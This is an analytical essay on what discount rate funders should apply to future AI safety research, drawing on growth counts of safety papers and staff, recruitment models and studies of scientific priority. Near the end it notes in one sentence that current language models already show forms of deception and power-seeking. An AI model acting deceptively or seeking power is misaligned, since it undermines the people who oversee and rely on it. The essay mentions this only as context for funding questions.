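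Funders are also unsure how quickly returns diminish. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used an exponent of 0.375 for GiveWell's spending in 2021, although it treats returns to grants as logarithmic by default. At 25% growth, that exponent gives a discount rate of 8%. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt still favours the logarithmic model for the difficulty of making breakthroughs, but concedes that slower diminishing returns may suit research funding, since there may be a virtually unlimited supply of mediocre research to fund.

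### Very small fields

A logarithmic curve cannot describe the start of a field, because it would make the first researcher infinitely valuable. In practice, the first few people may get little done because, as *A cause can be too neglected* notes, they have no earlier work to build on, no experienced colleagues to learn from and an audience that has never heard of the problem. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* rejected adaptation to extreme heat as a cause because they could not find a single organisation to fund. Another commenter points out that doubling funding from $1 million would have done almost nothing to get a COVID vaccine to the world, while doubling it from $100 billion would have helped a great deal.

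Later researchers can also make earlier ones more useful. Feng attributes increasing returns to spillovers like this, such as when a technical standard works better as more people adopt it. Similarly, a second researcher can check the first one's results, and a tenth may make shared tools worth building.

The best measurements are of research groups. *The extensive nature of group quality* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) models a group's strength as the sum of what its members do alone and what each pair gains from working together. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so each recruit adds more than the one before, until the group is too big for everyone to work with everyone else. Kenna and Berche tested this on the grades that British assessment panels gave university departments. Quality per head rose with size up to about 25 people in physics and about 12 in applied mathematics, and much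 more slowly after that. In pure mathematics, where people mostly work alone or in pairs, they found no such turning point.

Good departments may attract more staff, but Kenna and Berche reply that this would not explain why the effect weakens at a particular size. However, *Academic research groups* (2015), a later paper on the same theory, acknowledges that several analyses of citation counts found no evidence of a critical mass. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) finds that German research groups in three fields have increasing returns at some sizes and at least constant returns at all other sizes. None of these studies is about whole fields. Ten researchers at ten universities may gain much less from one another than ten in the same corridor, or they may gain nearly as much if they share their work online.

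If increasing returns hold in a small field, the discount rate is negative until the field reaches a certain size. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of an extra research year rises in proportion to the number of researchers up to ten, then falls in inverse proportion. A year of work in a field of 3 is then worth 9 times as much as one in a field of 300, compared with 100 times under logarithmic returns throughout. If the field grows at 25% a year, it takes more than five years to get from 3 researchers to 10, and an extra research year becomes more valuable throughout that period. After about eleven years, the field has 33 researchers, and an extra research year is worth the same as at the start. With a constant 20% discount rate, it would be worth only 9% as much as at the start.

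## How does an early entrant make a difference that would not have happened anyway?

An early researcher can draw in people who would otherwise have worked on something else, without whom the field might be smaller. They can also get results that others might have reached only a few years later. Or they can influence which questions and methods others take up, in which case the field without them might have the same number of people working on worse (or better) ideas. The case for a 20% research discount rate relies mostly on recruitment, which is also the easiest of these effects to model mathematically.

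### Recruitment

Cotton-Barratt's two models of research with a deadline, one in which extra work compounds and one in which it doesn't, also apply to people. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and grows by 25% a year. If existing members cause all the growth, by teaching, hiring and persuading colleagues, one extra person at time t has by a later date T become

e^(g(T − t))

people, where g is the continuous growth rate (0.223 for growth of 25% a year). After eight years, that is about six people. Growth of this kind is endogenous, meaning that it comes from within the field.

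Growth is exogenous if newcomers arrive for reasons unrelated to the number of existing members, such as the release of a famous AI model or a large new source of funding. An early entrant then adds only one person to the field's later size, or less than one on average if members sometimes leave.

The table shows what happens if all that matters is how many people the field has in eight years' time.

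| Source of growth | Extra people after eight years | Value lost by joining a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Members cause all of it | 6.0 | 20% |
| Members cause half of it | 2.4 | 10.6% |
| Outside events cause all of it | 1 | 0% |
| Outside events cause all of it, and members leave at 5% a year | 0.67 | −5% |

All four cases can produce exactly the same growth curve, so a funder can't tell which one applies from a chart of the field's size. The funder could learn more by asking newcomers what drew them in, or by checking whether universities with an early researcher later produced more specialists than similar universities without one. But a student who credits one mentor might have found another, so the average number of recruits per member is probably higher than the number that one more member would add.

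Sempere (2021), in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, models both kinds of growth. The work began during a fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute with Philip Trammell as mentor, and Sempere and Trammell presented the model in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*. A movement in the model has money and members, and it divides both between direct work and recruitment. Members can also earn money for the movement, which can hire outsiders at the going wage. The number of members, L, changes at the rate

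L′ = r₂L + recruits gained through spending and members' time

Here r₂ combines spontaneous growth with losses from death and fading commitment. Sempere sets it at −5% a year in a worked example, and according to a note in the draft, Trammell strongly suspects that it is negative in reality. Recruitment also has steeply diminishing returns. In the example, spending 1% more of members' time on recruiting brings in only 0.22% more recruits.

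Sempere then looks for the division of money and labour that does the most good over time. For a movement that can afford it, the best amount to spend on recruitment does not depend on how many members it starts with. The movement recruits until further recruits are no longer worth the cost, and hires help if it has too few members. Under these equations, an extra member at the start therefore leads to no additional recruits. They contribute only their own work until they leave, and have a two-thirds chance of still being a member after eight years. The movement still eventually grows by about 3% a year through its own efforts.

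In the long run, the best plan nearly always puts almost all labour into either direct work or recruitment. When wages and the difficulty of recruiting stay constant, the choice depends on whether r₂ is higher than the return on capital, adjusted for impatience and diminishing returns. If r₂ is negative and capital earns more than the discount rate, direct work is the better choice.

These results depend on a field being able to pay for recruitment. A young research field may be unable to hire outsiders to supervise its doctoral students, because only its own members know the subject. If supervision limits the field's growth, an extra early researcher lets it take in more people, and the top half of the table is closer to the truth. Sempere's draft, marked as work in progress, also finds that some small movements could not afford the best plan, and does not work out what they should do once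 their money runs out.

### Counting growth once

When members do drive growth, joining late seems to have two disadvantages. A late entrant has less time to recruit and joins a more crowded field, where each person adds less. If we added these two effects together, we would discount at 2g. With 25% annual growth, that would raise the research discount rate from 20% to 36%.

This would count the same growth twice. The extra person has become e^(g(T − t)) people by T, and with logarithmic returns each of them adds 1/N(T). Because N(T) is N(t) × e^(g(T − t)), the total is

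e^(g(T − t)) / N(T) = 1/N(t)

The percentage by which a new entrant enlarges the field falls at rate g as t increases. In the field of 100, someone who joins now makes it 1% larger in year eight, while someone who joins next year makes it 0.8% larger. Crowding affects both entrants' recruits equally, so the early entrant's only advantage is the extra year of recruiting.

Someone extending the Center for AI Safety's models, which count only a participant's own research, could easily make this mistake. They might add the participant's recruits and give everyone's work less weight as the field becomes more crowded. Those changes would already make entering a year late 20% less valuable, so applying a further 20% discount because early entrants recruit more people would be double-counting.

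A rate slightly above g can still be reasonable if the field produces benefits every year until T, because an early entrant's 1% addition then also lasts for more years. Its total value is (T − t)/N(t). A year's delay reduces that value by 24% instead of 20% when twenty years remain, and by less than 22% when fifty remain.

### When a field stops growing

Exponential growth eventually ends, and an early entrant's advantage depends on what happens then. A simple way to model this is a logistic curve, on which growth slows as the field approaches a maximum size M:

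N′ = gN(1 − N/M)

Suppose the field of 100 can never exceed 1,000 people. It now adds about 20 people a year, so one extra person moves it about 18 days ahead on the same growth curve. After ten years, the field has 2.8 more people than it would have had otherwise, compared with 9.3 more under exponential growth. After twenty years the difference is back to slightly less than one person, and after thirty it has almost disappeared, because the field would have filled up anyway.

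Adding up the extra people in every year gives M/(gN), or about 45 years of work. The same push gives only 9 years if it comes when the field has 500 members. Early entry is still worth more, but the maximum size of the field limits its value.

The discount rate also changes as the field grows. If we measure the value of joining by its effect on the field's size at a fixed later date, this value falls at a continuous rate of g(1 − 2N/M). A one-year delay reduces it by about 16% when the field is at a tenth of its maximum size, and by almost nothing at half its maximum size. Beyond that point the rate is negative, so joining later has a larger effect, because the effect of joining earlier has more time to fade.

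Whether an early entrant can also raise the maximum depends on why growth stops. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) describes people by their awareness of a movement and their inclination towards it, meaning how favourable they are or would be if they knew more. The movement consists of people who know a lot about it and like it. Publicity raises awareness, while advocacy mainly improves inclination.

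Cotton-Barratt describes four possible outcomes for a movement. It may reach saturation, when it has enough people for all the useful work, or acceptance, when nearly everyone agrees with it. In these two cases its eventual size is fixed, so recruiting someone only makes growth happen sooner. It may also end in controversy, when nearly everyone knows about it but many people don't support it, or in collapse, when its supporters lose interest or turn against it. In these last two cases, early members can also affect its eventual size.

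When the eventual size is fixed, the extra work from a push is

(eventual size − current size) × time gained

In Cotton-Barratt's example, a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will eventually have 100,000. Ten extra members put its growth one day ahead, which produces 90,000 extra days of work, or about 25 years for each new member. Each new member adds only about 2.5 years if the movement will stop at 20,000 members, and 2,500 years if it will reach 10 million.

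These figures are probably too high, because recruiting one person does not advance everyone else's awareness by the same amount. Cotton-Barratt expects the overestimate to be less than tenfold. The formula also gives work the same value whenever it happens. A 2017 foreword adds that larger movements spend more effort on coordination, so doubling a movement's size may fall well short of doubling its value.

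A push can also backfire. Suppose the movement of 10,000 is heading for a million members, and a controversial campaign brings in 300 people but permanently puts off 1% of potential supporters. The campaign speeds up growth by a month, but the movement ends up with 10,000 fewer members. Cotton-Barratt calculates that twenty years after growth stops, the campaign has prevented more than twice as much work as it created, although it would look like a success if judged by its 300 recruits.

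One reader of Cotton-Barratt's forum post pointed out that a movement can also stop growing because it has reached everyone it can efficiently reach. In research fields, the number of funded jobs is another limit. If that number is fixed, an extra applicant who gets a job displaces someone else, and the gain is only the difference in quality between the two people's work.

### Results that others would have reached later

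An entrant who recruits nobody can still speed up discoveries. If someone else would have made the same discovery D years later, the entrant's counterfactual impact is D years of the discovery's benefits. If a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, finding it two years sooner saves 2,000 lives, however many the drug saves in total.

The gap before someone else makes the same discovery is shorter in a crowded field. Suppose each of the other researchers has a 1% chance per year of making it. The expected wait is 33 years if there are three of them and four months if there are 300. The wait is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of other researchers, as is the value of an extra researcher under logarithmic returns. This is another way to explain diminishing returns, so it should not be added to the discount rate as a separate effect.

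*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) provides unusually direct evidence from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Nearly all journals require authors to put each structure in a public database, which keeps it secret until publication. This let Hill and Stein identify teams that had worked out the structure of the same or a very similar protein without seeing each other's results. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

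The losing team's structure came out an average of 0.36 years after the winner's. In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine released its structure in June 2013, and a team at Leiden University released a nearly identical one nine weeks later. If a structure is useful for the next twenty years, having it 0.36 years sooner accounts for less than 2% of its value. A funder who credited the winner with the whole discovery would overstate its impact more than fiftyfold. Citations are a poor measure of this difference. Losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning ones, so the winners got 56% of the total.

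Hill and Stein chose races in which both teams were close to publishing, so the gap between their results was bound to be short. When the losing team had collected its data but not yet submitted a structure to the database, its results came out 2.13 years after the winner's. This probably overstates how much time the winner saved, because many losing teams responded by expanding their projects. For the 95% of projects that were not in a late race, nobody knows how long the same result would otherwise have taken.

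Contested projects also tended to be more important, averaging 26 citations in five years compared with 17 for the rest. Stein (2021) reports that proteins with more scientific potential attract more competition, and that researchers finish work on them faster but to a lower standard. Funders who choose projects only for their importance may therefore pick the ones that others are most likely to complete soon anyway.

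Asking researchers how much competition they face may produce overestimates. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, whereas the database suggests 3%. A modeller who relied on such answers would underestimate how much difference a researcher makes.

The results may not carry over to more open-ended research. The question of a protein's structure has one right answer, so another team can usually find it. But two teams studying how to make an AI system safe might develop different methods, and later researchers might build on whichever came first.

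### Setting a field's direction

Early papers get more attention. In *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, Newman (2008) examined a model in which papers that already have many citations are more likely to get new ones. The earliest papers get a head start because there is little else to cite, and they keep it as the field grows. Newman compared the model with 2,407 papers on networks, mostly in physics, from 1998 to 2008. The earliest tenth averaged 101 citations each, and the second tenth averaged 26. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) finds that the founding paper on scale-free networks has 9.78 times as many citations as the trend among 692 later papers would predict.

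The citation advantage of early papers is weak evidence that early researchers change a field's direction. Newman's model produces the advantage almost regardless of what the papers contain. If another group had published first, it might have received the citations instead, with little effect on the research that followed. Newman also built the sample around five early, well-cited papers, which raises the average for the first group. Later work can still stand out. When Newman compared papers only with others from about the same time, the most successful were spread fairly evenly over the ten years.

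The advantage also depends on whether a field is really new. Newman found no such effect for research on stem cells in the adult brain. The discovery of these cells led to much further work, but within an established field that already had a literature to cite. New topics in AI safety may be similar, since researchers often bring methods and ideas from the rest of machine learning.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) comes closer to observing a field without one of its leaders. It studies 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Leaving out the leaders' own papers, it compares 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had worked to 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

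After a leading scientist's death, publications by former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while publications by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Subtracting only the leader's work and their co-authors' lost work would therefore misrepresent what the field would be like without the leader, because other people moved in.

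Most of the newcomers had done little or no previous work in the subfield. They drew more on ideas from outside it, and their papers were unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%. Very few of the scientists who died had recently edited journals or sat on government grant panels, so Azoulay and colleagues doubt that they had deliberately kept others out. They think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such prominent figures. In the working-paper version, they conclude that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

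This complicates the recruitment argument, because a prominent early researcher may attract some people while discouraging others. Those who stay away are hard to count, and an estimate that included only the researcher's students and co-authors would overstate the growth the researcher caused.

The study offers less evidence about the first years of a field, when a founder may be the main reason anyone else joins, because its scientists worked in established areas of biomedicine and died at a median age of 61. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure. Still, someone could plausibly help a field when it is small and hold it back thirty years later, a possibility the Center's models don't include. At a 20% discount rate this omission would matter little, because work thirty years away has a weight of about 0.001. At 4% the weight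 is 0.29, so any harm a researcher did late in their career could noticeably reduce the estimated benefit of recruiting them.

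## How fast do research fields grow, and what rate would that imply?

If returns are logarithmic, the Center for AI Safety's 20% research discount rate corresponds to a field growing by 25% a year. The Center supported this discount rate with a guess about one subfield. Several counts of AI safety research now exist, with growth estimates ranging from about 10% to 120% a year.

### Organisations, staff and applicants

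A September 2025 list covers 70 technical AI safety research organisations, of which 68 were still active, with about 620 full-time staff. Exponential curves for 2010 to 2025 give growth of 24% a year for organisations and 21% for staff. If an extra research year is worth 1/N, growth of G implies a discount rate of G/(1 + G), which would be 19% based on organisations and 17% based on staff.

The staff figure contains almost no information about past hiring, because the calculation gives each organisation its 2025 headcount in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. This makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow. Someone who was around in 2015 would have guessed that the whole field had at most 30 researchers, and getting from 30 to 620 in ten years takes growth of 35% a year. A similar calculation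 from a 2022 list used straight-line growth from zero for every organisation, which gave 28% a year, or a discount rate of 22%.

The 2022 model predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, and the newer list has 28% more. Some of the difference is probably due to a more thorough search, because the newer list includes organisations that the older one missed. The newer list also has at least one error, because Apart Research appears twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other.

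Readers objected that the list leaves out people who do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation, particularly in universities and Chinese institutes. This undercount wouldn't affect the discount rate if the list always included the same share of the field, because the estimated growth rate would still be correct. But evidence from published papers suggests that the number of omitted researchers is growing faster than the number listed, in which case the list understates the field's growth.

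For policy, governance and advocacy, the same exercise found 45 organisations with 489 staff. Their growth fits a straight line well, although it sped up around 2023. Suppose a field started from nothing fifteen years ago and adds the same number of people every year. It will grow by 6.7% next year, which implies a discount rate of 6.3%, and by a smaller percentage each year after that. Research twenty years away has a weight of 15/35, or 0.43, which is about what GiveWell's 4% rate gives. The number of Google Scholar profiles with the tag "AI governance" grew by 88% a year, from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, but some of those people had presumably worked on the subject for years before adding the tag.

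Interest in a research field can grow much faster than employment in it. One example is MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by someone who helped to build MATS, reports that applications from would-be fellows grow 1.8-fold a year and applications from mentors 2.2-fold, while "deployed research talent" grows only 1.25-fold. The post does not explain how it measures deployed talent. These growth rates imply discount rates of 44%, 55% and 20% respectively.

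The last of these is the most relevant, because applicants who find no place in the field don't crowd it. According to comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. But growth in employment could catch up. By one estimate from spring 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish technical safety fellowships in 2026, more than three times the number of staff on the 2025 list. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security. If only a quarter of the 2026 fellows took new full-time jobs in the field, its staff would grow by 80 to 100% in one year, which implies a discount rate of 45 to 50%. Either growth is about to speed up a lot or the list misses many of the places where fellows go to work.

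### Published papers

The highest growth rate comes from a count of AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. An AI model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that the three accepted from 2019 onwards, and classified 2,328 as AI safety. The number rose from 9 in 2019 to 48 in 2022 and 744 in 2025. This growth of 109% a year implies a discount rate of 52%. Research three years away would then have a weight of 0.11, compared with 0.51 at the Center's rate.

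The average growth rate starts from only nine papers, so a small change in that count would change it a lot. Growth was also uneven, with the number of safety papers rising by 19% in 2021 and by 266% in 2024. The conferences themselves grew by 29% a year, from 2,701 accepted papers in 2019 to 12,249 in 2025. The share of those papers that were about safety grew by 62% a year.

Broader definitions give much slower growth. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used keywords to find papers at six conferences on "responsible AI", which includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. The number rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, or 29% a year. At the four general conferences of the six, responsible AI has stayed at around 8% of accepted papers since 2019, so the growth mostly reflects that of machine learning as a whole.

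The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, uses a broad definition of AI safety research, which covers about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that annual output grew by 312% over that period, or 33% a year. ETO's *AI safety*, a page of national statistics, shows that articles with US authors grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024 (11% a year), and those with Chinese authors by 365% (36% a year). ETO's *The state of global AI research* finds that all AI research more than doubled from 2017 to 2022, which implies growth of at least 15% a year.

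| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Research discount rate under logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety articles with US authors | 2019–2024 | 11% | 10% |
| All AI research articles | 2017–2022 | At least 15% | At least 13% |
| Technical safety staff, 2025 method | 2010–2025 | 21% | 17% |
| Technical safety organisations | 2010–2025 | 24% | 19% |
| "Deployed research talent" | Not stated | 25% | 20% |
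| Technical safety staff, 2022 method | 2000–2022 | 28% | 22% |
| Responsible-AI papers at six conferences | 2019–2025 | 29% | 22.5% |
| AI safety articles worldwide | 2018–2023 | 33% | 25% |
| Safety's share of papers at three conferences | 2019–2025 | 62% | 38% |
| Applications to be a MATS fellow | Not stated | 80% | 44% |
| "AI governance" profiles on Google Scholar | 2022–2025 | 88% | 47% |
| Safety papers at three conferences | 2019–2025 | 109% | 52% |
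| Applications to be a MATS mentor | Not stated | 120% | 55% |

### Which growth rate belongs in the model?

The right figure depends on why growth is supposed to make later research less valuable. Headcount is the right measure if researchers duplicate each other's work, but the cumulative number of papers is closer if earlier research uses up the easy problems. The cumulative number of conference safety papers, counted from 2019, more than doubled in 2025.

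If the reason for discounting is that early researchers recruit later ones, only the growth that existing members cause should count. The 109% figure is then much weaker evidence for a high discount rate. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a verified link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. Papers without such a link account for about 85% of the increase, although the search probably missed around a tenth of the affiliations. Some of these researchers may have entered the field because of what safety organisations published. But the number of papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, soon after ChatGPT had made language models a mainstream topic, and much of that rise might have happened anyway. If existing members caused only 15% of the growth, or about 16% a year, the recruitment argument would give a discount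 rate of about 14%, lower than the 17% from the slower-growing staff count.

Papers and people also differ in quality. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* collects close to 4,000 papers and describes most of them as not substantive. This wouldn't affect the growth rate if the substantive share were constant, but if the recent increase is mostly filler, useful research is growing more slowly than the number of papers.

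The comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* contain a similar dispute about whether MATS participants have got worse as the programme has grown. The post's author says mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores have all improved. A critic finds it obvious that the typical participant has got worse, and says half could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth programmes thinks quality fell slightly, though the fourth also had more very weak participants.

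They are partly arguing about different skills, and the discount rate depends on which skills make research useful. The time weight applies to a research year of fixed quality, so the value of that year should fall as everyone else's quality-adjusted effort grows. If headcount grows by 25% a year and average usefulness falls by 10% a year, effort grows by 12.5% a year and the discount rate is 11%. If usefulness instead rises by 10% a year, the discount rate is 27%.

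Growth in the whole field can also hide topics that remain almost empty. Adversarial robustness, the Center's reference topic, was the largest area of safety research at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022, until interpretability overtook it in 2023. Interpretability now has 657 papers in the count. AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, has 9. A 52% discount rate would greatly overstate the crowding in a topic like that. (Conference papers do understate work on newer topics, since much of it appears only in preprints, reports and blog posts.)

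### How long does fast growth last?

The growth in the conference figures can't continue for long. If safety's share of papers kept growing by 62% a year from its 2025 level of 6.1%, in less than six years every accepted paper would be about safety. Growth may already be slowing. The share for 2026 is 8.3%, an increase of 37%, though it does not yet include NeurIPS.

Science as a whole has grown for centuries, but far more slowly. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four publication databases and found that output had grown by an average of 4.1% a year since the beginnings of modern science, or a doubling about every 17 years. Under logarithmic returns, that would justify a discount rate of only 3.9%. The growth rate changed over time, and a model with four or five periods, each with its own rate, fitted the data best.

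In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued that science could not keep growing exponentially, because a further hundredfold increase would require more scientists than there were people. He expected growth to follow a logistic curve instead. Young fields can slow down for a similar reason. Bettencourt and colleagues described their six new fields with models adapted from epidemiology, in which an idea spreads from one researcher to another. In these models, a field grows quickly while many potential recruits have yet to encounter the idea, and more slowly as fewer remain.

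It is hard to predict when growth will level off, because the early part of a logistic curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. One reader thought the 2025 staff data were already levelling off. The reply was that the list dates from September, so it omits organisations founded later in the year.

The timing of the slowdown greatly affects the value of programmes whose benefits come late. The table below uses the same simplified career as before, a constant stream of research until year 60. The field grows by 25% a year at first and then by 4.1%, the growth rate of science as a whole. Values are in years of present research.

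| Growth of 25% a year lasts | Value if research starts now | Value if research starts in 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10.3 | 6.3 |
| 10 years | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| 20 years | 4.7 | 0.93 |
| All 60 years | 4.5 | 0.75 |

The Center's fixed 20% rate corresponds to the last row. If fast growth ends after ten years, the fixed rate undervalues research that starts now by less than a third, but research that starts in eight years is worth more than three times its value under the fixed rate. If fast growth ends after five years, research with the later start is worth more than eight times its value under the fixed rate. For a programme that recruits high school students, it is therefore worth forecasting when growth will slow instead of extending the recent rate to 2085.

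## When might later research be worth more?

Growth figures show how crowded a field is becoming, and crowding is usually a reason to discount later research. But a researcher who starts in eight years may know better which problems matter, and may have better tools and more advanced AI models to study. If these gains outpace the crowding, the research discount rate is negative.

The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that people disagree about its 20% discount rate, and compares it with a rate of −20%. At 20%, a year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now, roughly when a current undergraduate could finish a PhD. At −20%, it is worth 0.23 years (1/1.2^8) of that later research. Two funders using these rates would differ by a factor of 26 in how much they value the student's future research relative to research today.

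### How quickly would research have to improve?

Suppose a field grows by a fraction G each year and has logarithmic returns. Suppose also that better knowledge and tools make a research year more useful by a fraction u each year. Research starting next year then has a weight of

(1 + u)/(1 + G)

and the research discount rate is 1 minus that weight. The table assumes growth of 25% a year, which gives the Center's rate when usefulness doesn't change.

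| Yearly gain in usefulness | Gain over eight years | Research discount rate | Research years in eight years' time that equal one today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 20% | 6.0 |
| 8% | 1.9-fold | 13.6% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 6-fold | 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 26-fold | −20% | 0.23 |

Someone who accepts the Center's view that the field is growing fast needs to expect a 26-fold gain in eight years to reach a discount rate of −20%. If the field isn't growing, a fourfold gain is enough.

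A negative rate also needs an end date. At a constant −20%, a sixty-year career starting today would be worth about 309,000 years of research done today, and its last decade would account for 84% of that value. In safety research, the natural end date is when people need the answer. Research could become more valuable every year until then and be worth nothing afterwards.

### Nearsightedness

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord uses "nearsightedness" to mean the difficulty of seeing what a distant problem will look like. Suppose someone spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. It may turn out that AI was not the greatest risk, that they studied the wrong part of it, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that policy mattered more. In any of these cases, the decade would have been better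 spent later, when the problem was clearer.

Ord finds it "quite plausible" that direct research done now is worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. At the time, Ord expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. A tenfold rise over thirty years is 8% a year, which would only reduce the Center's rate to 13.6%. If the whole rise came within ten years, perhaps because a new kind of AI replaced the old one, it would be 26% a year and almost exactly cancel 25% growth. Some of the tenfold gap comes from the chance that others would have done the work anyway, so a modeller who already subtracts that work would count it twice by including the full gap in the rate.

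Some researchers have guessed that nearsightedness is much weaker than this. Cotton-Barratt collected five estimates from colleagues of how well present work suits AI that arrives within 20 years, relative to AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. The ratios ranged from 0.5 to 3, with a median of 1.5. Spread over the 35 years between the midpoints of those periods, the median is only about 1% a year and the highest about 3%. However, the colleagues gave these numbers without discussing them, and the ratios leave out any loss common to both periods.

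Another approach is to ask how quickly research goes out of date. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) assume that the stock of safety research loses about 3% of its value a year, with a plausible range of 1 to 20%. If people will use the research only at a fixed later date, work done a year later has one less year to go out of date, so a 3% annual loss implies a discount rate of about −3%.

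Cook and Corlouer also guess that 1 to 30% of research on current language models would still be useful if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, did not arrive until 2050. To get a yearly loss, they spread the decline over 38 years, although 2050 was only 28 years away when they wrote. Over 28 years, the loss is 4 to 15% a year. Their 3% could still be right if other kinds of safety research stay useful for longer, but all these figures are guesses, some made after about five minutes' thought.

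Despite this depreciation, their model implies that funders should spend sooner, at 5 to 35% of their capital a year in most scenarios. Actual spending was at most 3%. The model favours an early start partly because it assumes that doubling a year's research spending increases the research produced by only 23%. If so, spreading a budget evenly over ten years produces five times as much research as spending it all in the tenth year. Depreciation at 3% a year would remove only about a seventh of the research produced by spreading the budget.

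### One rate for different kinds of work

Ord does not recommend doing everything later. Three kinds of work are worth more when they come early:

- course setting, which means finding out whether an effort is heading in the right direction and changing it if not;
- self-improvement, such as education or better management, which makes later work more productive and needs little upkeep;
- growth, which means using labour now to get more labour or money later, for example by recruiting people.

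Ord thinks work on growth or direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value if people do it now. Over thirty years, that corresponds to a discount rate of about 7%, while the tenfold loss from doing direct research too early corresponds to about −8%, so no single rate can represent both. If both comparisons use the same later research as the baseline, an hour of recruiting today could be worth a hundred times as much as an hour of direct research today.

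Running a student course is growth work, but the Center's models measure its benefit as the direct research that students do years later. Ord's argument would support running the course soon and giving the students' later research a weight above 1. A low or negative discount rate is therefore a reason to value courses more highly when their students will take a long time to become researchers, but not a reason to postpone those courses.

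A piece of research can also belong to more than one category. Ord acknowledges that early direct research may show whether a risk is credible, attract academics to the subject or keep a movement from becoming too abstract. A modeller could apply a negative discount rate to a paper's results and a positive one to its influence on later researchers. The Center's interpretability example concerns only this influence.

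Researchers can also move to new problems more easily than existing results can be applied to them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that direct work on urgent scenarios builds a research community that could move to other problems if there turns out to be more time. A doctorate on an obsolete method may still teach someone how to do research. The nearsightedness discount should therefore be smaller for training a researcher than for commissioning a particular study.

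### Steps that extra people cannot shorten

Ord's remaining reason for starting early is serial depth, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. If one research result depends on another, a large team that arrives late may have nothing useful to do until a small team finishes the earlier step.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. They have to identify possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably several times over, and no number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. AI experiments have the same limitation. More computing power allows researchers to run more experiments at once, but each training run contains calculations that must wait for earlier ones.

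Suppose a safety method must be ready in twenty years and requires four steps in sequence, each taking five years. A team that starts today will finish just in time, but one that starts next year will miss the deadline, even if it is ten times as large and can do each step at half the cost.

Better tools can weaken this argument if they make the steps faster as well as cheaper. If each step takes only two and a half years from year ten onwards, a team could wait ten years and still finish on time. A team that started today would finish five years early. Trammell makes a similar point about the factory, where an accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes at once.

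A constant discount rate is a poor model of research whose steps must be done in order. Delay does no harm while there is slack in the schedule, but once the slack is gone, one more year can make the whole chain late. Also, only work on the current step benefits from an early start. That might justify funding a few researchers on a foundational problem now, but we can infer little from it about the value of the next hundred recruits.

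It isn't clear how much safety research has this structure. Ord is less certain of serial depth than of any other factor, and notes that examples from business involve delays of a couple of years at most. Cook and Corlouer represent serial research as research that becomes more expensive as results accumulate. They were surprised to find that this also favours faster spending, but their model doesn't include a chain of steps.

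### Does current safety research carry over to later models?

The Center for AI Safety discusses a more specific objection to its 20% rate, which is that the most useful safety research may need more advanced models and concepts than exist today. It replies that advanced AI will probably come from deep learning, and that current language models already show forms of deception and power-seeking. It also expects benchmarks and evaluations of models' abilities and behaviour to remain useful even if the whole approach to AI changes. But it concedes that better models will make some safety research more relevant.

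Most of the problems researchers were studying in 2023 still exist. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) lists adversarial robustness, the Center's reference topic, among the unsolved challenges, although models have become better aligned on several measures. Even much older work often described the problems well. *How prescient was the early AI safety community* (2026) reports assessments of safety writing from before 2015. In two of them, the writing was rated mostly right about the nature of the problem and mostly wrong about the technology. That fits Ord's account of nearsightedness, but an AI model wrote the assessments and nobody vetted them.

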